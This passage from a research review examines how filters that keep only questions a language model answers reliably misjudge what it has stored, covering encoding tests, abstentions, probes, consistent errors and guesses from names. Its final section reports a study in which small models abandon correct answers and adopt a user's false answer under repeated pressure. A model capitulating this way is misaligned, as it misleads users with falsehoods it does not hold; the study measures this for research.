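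Disputed facts may produce the opposite pattern. Pan and colleagues found that models gave complete responses more often when the less common account appeared in more web documents. Complete responses were also more common for people, organisations and events (38.7%) than for consumer products (6.2%). If having two accounts makes a model's answers vary, a filter would discard more of the well-documented disputes than the obscure ones.

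A researcher can avoid many of these losses by adding dates and missing qualifiers before filtering, and by accepting any of several correct answers. Reporting the discard rate for each type of question would show which types still have losses. Applying the five tests to a random sample of discards would also help. If 30 of 100 sampled discards were mistakes, the true share among all discards would probably be between about 21% and 39%.

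## Can a model store a fact that it cannot answer reliably?

A model can also fail a filter because its answers really are wrong, missing or unstable. When a large recent model fails this way, its weights usually still contain the fact, at least for facts found in Wikipedia. The evidence is that the same model often gives the right answer when the prompt resembles the text it learned from. Very small models that fail usually do lack the fact.

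### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. They define both by a model's answers alone, so they can test commercial models whose weights are secret.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, researchers give it the start of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and breaks off at "along with bassist". The correct continuation is "Bobby Paterson". In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name.

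To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask four short questions. Two ask in different words who the bassist was. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and a language model grades the answers. The grade of question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

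where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Abstentions and partly right answers don't count. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5, a simple majority, on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four short questions.

Calderon and colleagues ran these tests on 2,150 facts and 13 models, with and without thinking (the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer), but always measured encoding without thinking. The table shows six of the models. The first four columns of figures are shares of all the facts, and the last is calculated from them.

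| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way | Encoded share of facts not known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 63% |
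| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without thinking. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but its detailed results support the slightly higher range.)

The last column matters most for filtering. If encoding is a fair test of storage, a filter that kept only the facts a model answers correctly without thinking would make many mistakes on a large model: 93% of the facts it removed for Gemini 3 Pro would be false discards, compared with 14% for Gemma 3 1B. Failing this filter is therefore good evidence that a very small model lacks a fact, but poor evidence that a frontier model does.

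These figures are for facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. Encoding rates are presumably lower for facts that appear only in obscure sources.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even though no test was harder than another. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the size of the gap still does not directly measure how much harder recall is.

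### Rare facts and reversed questions

The gap between what a model encodes and what it knows is widest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it knew 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. A filter based on knowing would wrongly discard the other 37% and 15%, and the remaining questions would make the model's memory look more skewed towards popular subjects than it is.

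Reversed questions were also harder. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 82.9% and both wordings of the reversed question for 74.0%. The published figures imply that it answered all four questions correctly for about 65% of encoded facts, compared with about 61% if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other. Answering correctly in one direction was therefore only weak evidence that GPT-5 could answer in the other.

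The difficulty almost disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Reversed questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link between the two names in a form they can recognise from either name, and that only recall depends on direction.

Multiple-choice results can overstate what a model has stored, though. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, on events from after the models' release. They kept only questions that three sizes of the model had answered wrongly in all 11 free-text attempts. When given options, the models answered 33–44% of these questions correctly. Chance explains part of this, but the largest model did best, so some of it was probably skilled guessing. A model might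 likewise choose the right band for Paterson by ruling out the others.

Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings of questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in overall success rates in any of them. Rewording checks can still be useful, because a model could fail on different facts in each wording and have the same overall success rate. If it gave wrong answers about 50 facts only in the formal wording and about 50 others only in the conversational one, the two rates would be equal, but a rewording check would discard all 100.

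### What thinking recovers

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only about 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. This difference supports the encoding test, because it shows that the test separates facts a model can still reach from facts it mostly can't. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare encoded facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

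The benefit is surprising because naming a bassist doesn't require several steps of reasoning. With thinking, models trained to think became more likely to be right in nearly all eight samples. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that the benefit for these models doesn't come mainly from more varied answers, which would make at least one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, were more often right at least once but less often right consistently. Prompting a model to reason before applying a consistency filter could therefore help the filter keep more stored facts for some models but fewer for others.

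Reasoning might also let a model work out an answer it has not stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. The filler contains no facts to reason from, so the extra computation alone must have helped, although some of that computation could still be inference.

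In another experiment, researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that stated the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. For example, the model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but the right one after reading its own list of related facts, which included the first nine kings. Recall and inference are hard to separate in this case, because the list may help the model recall the name but also rules out nine candidates.

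The method can make answers worse when the model invents the related facts. On the same questions, answers were right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

A wrong answer after thinking doesn't prove that a model can't recall the fact, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, and found that by default they don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helped, and further training can improve access to stored facts. A better prompt might therefore let GPT-5 recall some of the 12% of facts that it encoded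 but never knew.

### Does the passage give the answer away?

A weakness of the encoding test is that a passage about a band may contain enough clues for a model to infer the missing name without having stored the fact. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage, excluded answers that seemed easy to guess, and switched off thinking so that the model could not work out the answer in writing.

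The results also suggest that most passages reveal little about the answer. Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages as the larger models but completed only 14% of the facts. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the encoding test rarely missed a fact that a model could already recall when asked.

But a larger model may be better at using clues, even without writing any reasoning. If it had stored only that Bobby Paterson was a Glasgow bassist with links to Friends Again, it might combine those facts with clues in the passage to work out the name, rather than recall the fact being tested. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by running the same test on articles about events after a model's training ended. If the model completed 10% of those passages correctly, clues or guessing could also account for correct answers on roughly 10% of older passages.

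### Answers of "unsure"

Many filters, including Xie and colleagues' procedure, drop a question when the model abstains. Abstention is weak evidence of ignorance because "unsure" is one of the possible continuations, just as each answer is. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Washington state, gives "unsure" a probability of 0.30, "Olympia" 0.25 and every other reply less. At temperature zero it will abstain, although "Olympia", the correct answer, is more probable than any other answer.

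*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, December 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers told nine open-weight models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model abstained, they blocked that and other uninformative replies, forced the most likely remaining token and let the model continue. The table shows the share of correct answers on questions about the most common tenth of subjects in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

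| Model | "Unsure" allowed | "Unsure" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.3% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 16.7% |

Llama 3 70B gave twice as many right answers when it could not abstain, so dropping its abstentions would have removed many facts that it could produce. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not in the table, nearly doubled its share of right answers, from 8.1% to 15.6%, and Qwen2 7B more than doubled its share, from 3.9% to 9.3%. The effect was much smaller for the other three models in the table. More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies were abstentions, blanks or similar non-answers, and blocking them raised its share of right answers by only 3.8 percentage points, so fewer than 8% of its non-answers became right answers. Tao and colleagues don't report how many new wrong answers the method produced, and some of the new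 right ones may have been lucky guesses.

They base a much larger claim on a second measure, which counts a fact as retained if any of the model's 100 most likely tokens shares three consecutive letters with the answer. Llama 3 8B scored 90.5% on the same questions by this measure. The measure is far too lenient to support the claim, since a token such as "ing" would count as a match for "Washington".

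### Ranking answers by internal activity

In *Inside-Out*, the study with the Volvo bus example, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model stores but almost never produces. They define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For one question, they collect right and wrong answers, give each a score S, and compare every right answer with every wrong one:

K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs).

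K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal activity. A fact is hidden to the extent that K is higher with the internal score than with the output probabilities.

The bus question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When each answer was scored by the probability that Gemma would write it, "Volvo" scored higher than three wrong answers but lower than "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none, so K was 3/8. Another output score is the probability that the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Using this score raised K to 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

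Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They took 1,000 samples per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the true answer if it hadn't appeared. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary greatly between models. The researchers left out the roughly 8% of questions where every sample was right, because there was no wrong answer to compare. Those questions would show little hidden knowledge, so the gap across all questions would be somewhat smaller.

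On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On about a sixth of those questions, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the true answer above every wrong one. The 7.2% reported earlier for this pattern comes from a stricter test, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%. Chance can't easily explain the probe's result, because the published counts for the marriage questions imply an average of about 220 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first.

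### Does the probe add information of its own?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might learn to recognise right answers instead of detecting what the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues designed their study to prevent several forms of this. They removed overlaps between the training and test questions so that the probe couldn't learn the test facts themselves. They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, using the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model was confident or whether an answer was likely. K compares answers to the same question, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would not score higher.

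These controls don't rule out clues in the wording of the answers. The right answers used for training were the model's most likely replies, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which makes odd wording more likely. The probe could have learned partly to prefer tidy answers. In the example that best illustrates hidden knowledge, that preference would not be enough to rank the right answer above "BMW", which is also tidy. But a simple rule that a product's name contains its maker's name would rank "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above "BMW" without any knowledge of the bus.

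In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how strong such clues can be. They had models write conclusions to logic problems and then predicted which were right. For a model with 4 billion weights, a classifier given only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, while a probe of the model's internal activity reached 0.818. The visible features worked so well because the wrong answers were often fragments. Names of companies and spouses offer fewer clues of this kind, so the result doesn't directly refute *Inside-Out*. But Gekhman and colleagues report no comparison with a text-only classifier, so we can't tell how much of the 40% gap comes from such clues.

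Villuri and colleagues also argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, though only half of them did. Yet it gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid. The size of this lead separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A filter like Sun and colleagues', which asks a model to confirm one answer and reject another, would have discarded all these questions.

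This second objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how the answers rank, which doesn't change when the cut-off between "yes" and "no" moves. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own judgement of each answer among the output scores they compared with the probe. However, the probe's advantage in Villuri and colleagues' logic task shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Gekhman and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion weights, so their 40% gap may not apply to frontier models.

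Ye and colleagues offer some evidence that probes depend on what a model has learned. If a probe supplied its own information, it should work about as well on events the model never saw in training. Without worked examples in the prompt, their probes scored 71–83% on material from the training text and 51–64% on later events, while guessing would score about 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the later questions came from different sources and were ones the models had repeatedly failed. With five worked examples in the prompt, one probe reached 70% even on later events.

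The same study found that a probe could separate right from wrong answers about rare subjects 84% of the time, while the models expressed only 54% of the facts. The 30-point gap doesn't measure how many facts the models store but don't express, because a probe can identify wrong answers by detecting a model's uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain without having the right answer stored. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking is better evidence of stored facts, because general uncertainty about a question wouldn't place the right answer above the wrong ones.

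### From a ranking to a usable answer

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show that a model can use the fact. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick an answer from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2%, for the model's most likely answer, to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they added the true answer to the candidates. Much of the knowledge that the probe detected was therefore useless in practice, because the probe could choose the right answer only after someone had supplied it.

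Calderon and colleagues' encoding test is stricter in this respect, because the model has to produce the answer itself. They suggest that facts that seem hidden may only need the right context, which could be tested by giving Gemma the start of an article about the Volvo B58 and seeing whether it names the maker. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test with a much smaller hint, in which the model gets only the first token of the right answer and has to complete the rest. As a control, the model also gets the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally likely under the model. If it completes the right answer more readily than the wrong ones, the hint alone is less likely to explain its success.

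Leaving out facts that a model stores but cannot answer reliably does less harm in an experiment on knowledge conflicts than in a count of stored facts. If a count used Calderon and colleagues' facts and included only those GPT-5 knows without thinking, the result would be 62% of the facts, although GPT-5 recovers 95% when given a suitable passage.

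## Which answers pass the filters without reflecting stored knowledge?

A filter can also keep an answer that the model hasn't stored. Samples can agree because something other than a stored fact about the subject makes the model favour one answer. A wrong or unfounded answer can be stable for at least three reasons.

An answer may pass the filters because the model has stored a falsehood. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) describe a medical question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever order the options were in. This isn't a clear case of a stored falsehood, because a drug of the same class is a standard treatment for Lyme disease in other adults. The model may have stored that true association and missed the exception.

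The model may also guess from a surface cue. If someone has a Japanese-sounding name, it can answer "Japanese" every time without having stored anything about that person.

A model may also favour one option whatever the question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that Llama 3.2 1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies to four-option questions.

### Which of these count as parametric knowledge?

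All three kinds of answer come from the weights. Even a guess based on a person's name uses what the model has learned about which names are common where. That is parametric knowledge about names, but not about the person. Whether a study counts such an answer as stored knowledge depends on how it defines the term.

| Definition | Stored falsehood | Right guess from a name | Habit of choosing one option |
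|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: the answer passes the support check and the own-passage check | Counts | Counts | Can count on true-or-false questions |
| Sun and colleagues: the model accepts one answer and rejects the other in every wording | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count if the model always says "yes" |
| Calderon and colleagues: the model answers two direct and two reversed questions correctly | Doesn't count | Counts only if the model also gets the reversed questions right | Doesn't arise in free text |

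Reversed questions give some protection against guessing, because a model may guess a person's country from their name, but the country isn't enough to identify that person. Calderon and colleagues put a fact in a separate category if the model failed the encoding test but answered correctly with thinking, since the answer might be an educated guess.

Researchers studying knowledge conflicts usually want to keep falsehoods the model has stored, while those counting true facts should exclude them. Neither group should count a guess based on a person's name as a stored fact about that person. But a filter that requires correct answers keeps lucky guesses, and one that requires answers to agree can also keep wrong guesses.

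### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model keeps giving when sampled repeatedly. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and used an NLI model to test whether all 16 entailed one another. They classed the error as self-consistent if every pair passed and as inconsistent otherwise.

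The low temperature makes the 15-sample test easier to pass. If one of two possible one-token answers has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, all 15 samples give that answer about 21% of the time at that temperature and 83% of the time at 0.5. Mistakes by the NLI model can make the test harder to pass, since wrongly rejecting one of the 120 pairs is enough to misclassify a self-consistent error as inconsistent.

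The study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A larger share of a large model's errors would therefore pass a consistency filter. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 and 50, the share that passes rises from 14% to 33%.

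Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they didn't test this. Larger models also tend to give more repeatable answers, so where a small model gives varying wrong answers, a large one may repeat the same wrong answer.

They then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. Each test set contained right answers and only one of the two kinds of error. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

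| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probes of two models combined | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning, so almost by definition it fails to detect self-consistent errors. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary in meaning. If every self-consistent error had an entropy of 0 and 8% of right answers had a higher one, the AUROC would be 0.46, with ties counting half. The probe's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because these errors aren't defined by the internal activity that the probe reads.

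Ganesh and colleagues found a similar but less complete failure in 16 older models. They tried four detection methods on three multiple-choice datasets. The average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

The researchers also found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, stayed the same when they varied the prompt. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, varied much more. Stored falsehoods would explain the stable errors on TruthfulQA, but the researchers varied the prompts differently on the two tests. They only reordered the worked examples on TruthfulQA but reordered the answer options on Med-HALT, which may affect a model's answers more.

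*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports a medical case study in which more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-validated errors, even after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

A stable error doesn't show that the model lacks the right fact, either. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. In their example, a model has to decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The strong link between Einstein and relativity can outweigh the word "not" and lead the model to answer Einstein.

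GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist on 11.8% of 2,925 such questions. In 58% of those errors, it correctly answered two separate questions about the decisive fact. The errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone doesn't explain them. In a test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, meaning the samples disagreed about as much on right answers as on wrong ones. A consistency filter could therefore accept a wrong answer as stored knowledge even when the model has stored the relevant facts.

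### Does comparing models help?

Different models may not make the same self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same one. Tan and colleagues used this to build a detector. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on each model's internal activity, and combine the two error scores:

score = (1 − λ) s₁ + λ s₂,

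where s₁ comes from the model that answered, s₂ comes from the other model, and λ is the weight between 0 and 1 that works best on separate validation data.

Using Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. When they were trained and tested on the same dataset, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across four models and two datasets.

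Much of the gain may come from the second model storing more facts. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, adding a Llama with 3 billion weights raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the detector did not use the activity of the model that had answered. It therefore estimated whether the answer was true, not whether that model had stored it. A study of knowledge conflicts that used this detector as a filter would lose the stored falsehoods it needs.

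Models' errors overlapped much more in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The two overlap figures have different denominators. The 87% covers only cases where the models compared are wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model answers correctly. If a second model were wrong on 11% of the first model's self-consistent errors and gave the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both rates by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least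 one of them is wrong.

The choice of second model also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed more on wrong answers if they shared a developer or an architecture. When two closely related Llama models both missed a question on one multiple-choice test, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the 9.6% overlap between two models from 2024 may underestimate the overlap between current ones.

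### Changing the order of the options

Repeating a multiple-choice question with the options in the same order won't expose a habit of choosing one letter, because the habit produces the same answer each time. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions with the options in four orders, so that the right answer appeared once under each letter. Llama 3.2 1B was accurate when the right answer was at "A" and did worse than random guessing when it was anywhere else.

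Ali counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four orders of the options. A model that guesses with any fixed preference among the letters passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The rule also removes stored falsehoods. A conflict study could keep them by requiring the model to choose the same option in all four orders, whether right or wrong. A guessing model would then pass at most once in 64 questions, because its answers could agree on any of the four options.

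### Guessing from names

A language model can guess a fact about a person from their name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose name sounds Italian. The correct answer about Marais is therefore weak evidence that BERT had stored anything about him.

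One filter removes questions from the LAMA recall test that a model could answer by guessing from the subject's name. It drops questions whose subject's name contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. It also drops a question about a person if BERT, when asked where each part of the person's name is common, gives the right answer among its top three replies. With these questions removed, the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The score of a version that received a numerical code for each subject instead of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that the names had helped BERT and that the removed questions weren't simply easier.

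This filter also discards questions it should keep. Most French people have French names, so it removes many questions about them even if the model has stored the facts.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, combined the name filter with other tests. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it met four conditions:

- It was right.
- It was among the model's three likeliest continuations for at least five wordings of the question.
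- Their filters found no cue in the name or the wording that could explain it.
- The subject's Wikipedia page had at least 1,000 views by their measure.

They also asked about invented people, about whom a model can't have stored anything. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", and Llama 2 7B gave South Korea for "Ha Songmin". Both answers passed the test with five wordings. That test is fairly lenient, because an answer can pass without ever being the most likely one, but these results show that a rewording check can accept a guess if the name stays the same in every wording.

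The wording of a prompt can also cue an answer. GPT-2 XL gave Canada as the citizenship of an invented person, "Balo Windhair", and Canada was still among its ten most likely continuations when "he" or "she" replaced the name.

Saynova and colleagues then checked 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls information. Such cues could explain 510 of the model's right answers: the wording in 335 cases, the name in 155 and both in 20. The model may still have recalled some of these facts, but the filters also missed some cues. GPT-2 XL linked the invented name "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and no filter flagged it.

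Models' internal states also provide some evidence that recall and guessing differ. Saynova and colleagues measured which internal states mattered most for each of a model's answers and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier distinguished exact recall, answers based on cues, unstable guesses and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) used matched names to separate current models' recall of a person from cues in the name. They paired each of 995 public figures with up to four control names, which shared the figure's first name, shared the surname, differed from the full name by one edit, or were unrelated but matched for region and gender. They then asked three models whether each name belonged to a specific person they recognised.

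| Model | Recognised public figures | Claimed to recognise unrelated control names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |

Wang and Song excluded only notable people, so some of the control names may belong to real but obscure people. Even so, a model's answer that it recognises someone is imperfect evidence that it has stored anything about them.

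In another experiment, the models had to label short texts that didn't mention the person's job, using only the text. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the public figure's real type of occupation in 17.0% of cases. It never did so for unrelated names or for names sharing only a first name or surname, so these labels must have come from recognising the person. However, all three models often inferred gender from these control names as well.

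### A guess that passes every filter

A language model can make a good guess at a person's nationality from their name alone. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), a model choosing among 99 nationalities scored 0.776 with one prompting method, although it may have recognised some of the people. One error was labelling Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan, as Indian. If another model had stored nothing about Matharu and made the same guess in reply to a closed-book question, its answer could still pass all the filters.

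| Filter | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Support check | It writes a passage that describes Matharu as an Indian citizen, which entails the answer. |
| Own-passage check | It reads the passage and answers "Indian" again. |
| Repeat sampling | It gives "Indian" in at least nine of ten samples. |
| Rewording check | It answers "India" when asked which country Matharu comes from. |
| Confirmation | It accepts "Indian" and rejects "Kenyan". |
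| Comparison across models | A second model has learned the same link between names and countries and gives the same answer. |

The model guesses the nationality from the person's name, and none of these filters changes the name. Requiring a correct answer would remove this question, but it would keep the same kind of guess about everyone whose nationality is the one their name suggests.

A researcher can detect the guess by asking the same question about invented people with similar names. If the model answers "Indian" in 95% of samples for Matharu and 94% for the invented people, its answer is almost no evidence that it has stored anything about Matharu. If it mostly abstains on the invented names, it has probably recognised Matharu's.

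Asking about an invented person with a similar name can show that the name is enough to produce an answer, but not that the model lacks the fact. A model that has stored Jean Marais's nationality would answer "French" for him and might also answer "French" for the invented person. The researcher then needs a question in which the name suggests a wrong answer.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset that could help because it asks for the same fact using different names for the subject. For example, the singer Freddie Mercury was born Farrokh Bulsara in Zanzibar. Someone might guess England as his birthplace from the stage name, or Iran or India from the birth name. A model that answers "Zanzibar" for both names is probably not guessing from either one. But if it answers correctly only for "Freddie Mercury", it may have stored the birthplace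 without linking it to the less familiar name, so discarding the question could exclude a fact the model has stored.

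## How does filtering change the results of the studies that use it?

A filter determines which questions count towards a study's results. Most filters run separately for each model, so two models that start with the same questions are scored on different sets. Xie and colleagues' procedure, for example, kept about 7,950 PopQA questions for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4. If the questions kept for only one model are harder than the rest, the filter changes the comparison between the models as well as the sample size.

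### Different questions for each model

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested how easily models give up correct answers when a user contradicts them. Their protocol, Knowledge Answer Divergence, starts with 1,500 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA and two similar datasets. The model answers each question once in its original wording and once in a paraphrase, both at temperature zero, and the protocol keeps a question only if both answers are right. The user then argues for one false answer over up to four turns, using a contradiction, a confident assertion, a repetition and an appeal to authority. The user stops as soon as the model states the false answer as its own.

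Dutta and colleagues saved the conversation at that point and continued it in several separate ways. In one they repeated the question, and in another they asked it in a new conversation. The last two columns below are shares of the cases in which the model had adopted the false answer.

| Model | Passed both wordings | Adopted the false answer | Right when asked again | Right in a new conversation |
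|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 22 (1.5%) | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 (4.5%) | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 (11.6%) | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 (6.5%) | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 (16.1%) | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 (19.1%) | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 (6.5%) | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
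| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 (20.9%) | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |

The last column suggests that a model that adopts the false answer usually still stores the fact. The pass rates are low partly because the models are small, and strict grading probably lowers them further. In one later test, the grader marked eight of the 7B DeepSeek model's replies as failures, although three of them gave the right answer inside a sentence.

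Each added condition leaves fewer cases. The smallest DeepSeek model passed 22 questions and adopted the false answer on 20 of them, so its 45.0% in the fourth column is 9 of those 20. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

### Comparing models on shared questions

Across each model's own questions, adoption of the false answer fell by 34 points from Qwen 3.5 2B to Qwen 3.5 9B. On the 78 questions that all three Qwen 3.5 models passed, it fell by 45 points. To see why the two figures differ, split a model's rate on its own questions into two parts:

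R = w × R_shared + (1 − w) × R_other,

where w is the proportion of its questions that are shared, and R_shared and R_other are its rates on the shared questions and on the others.

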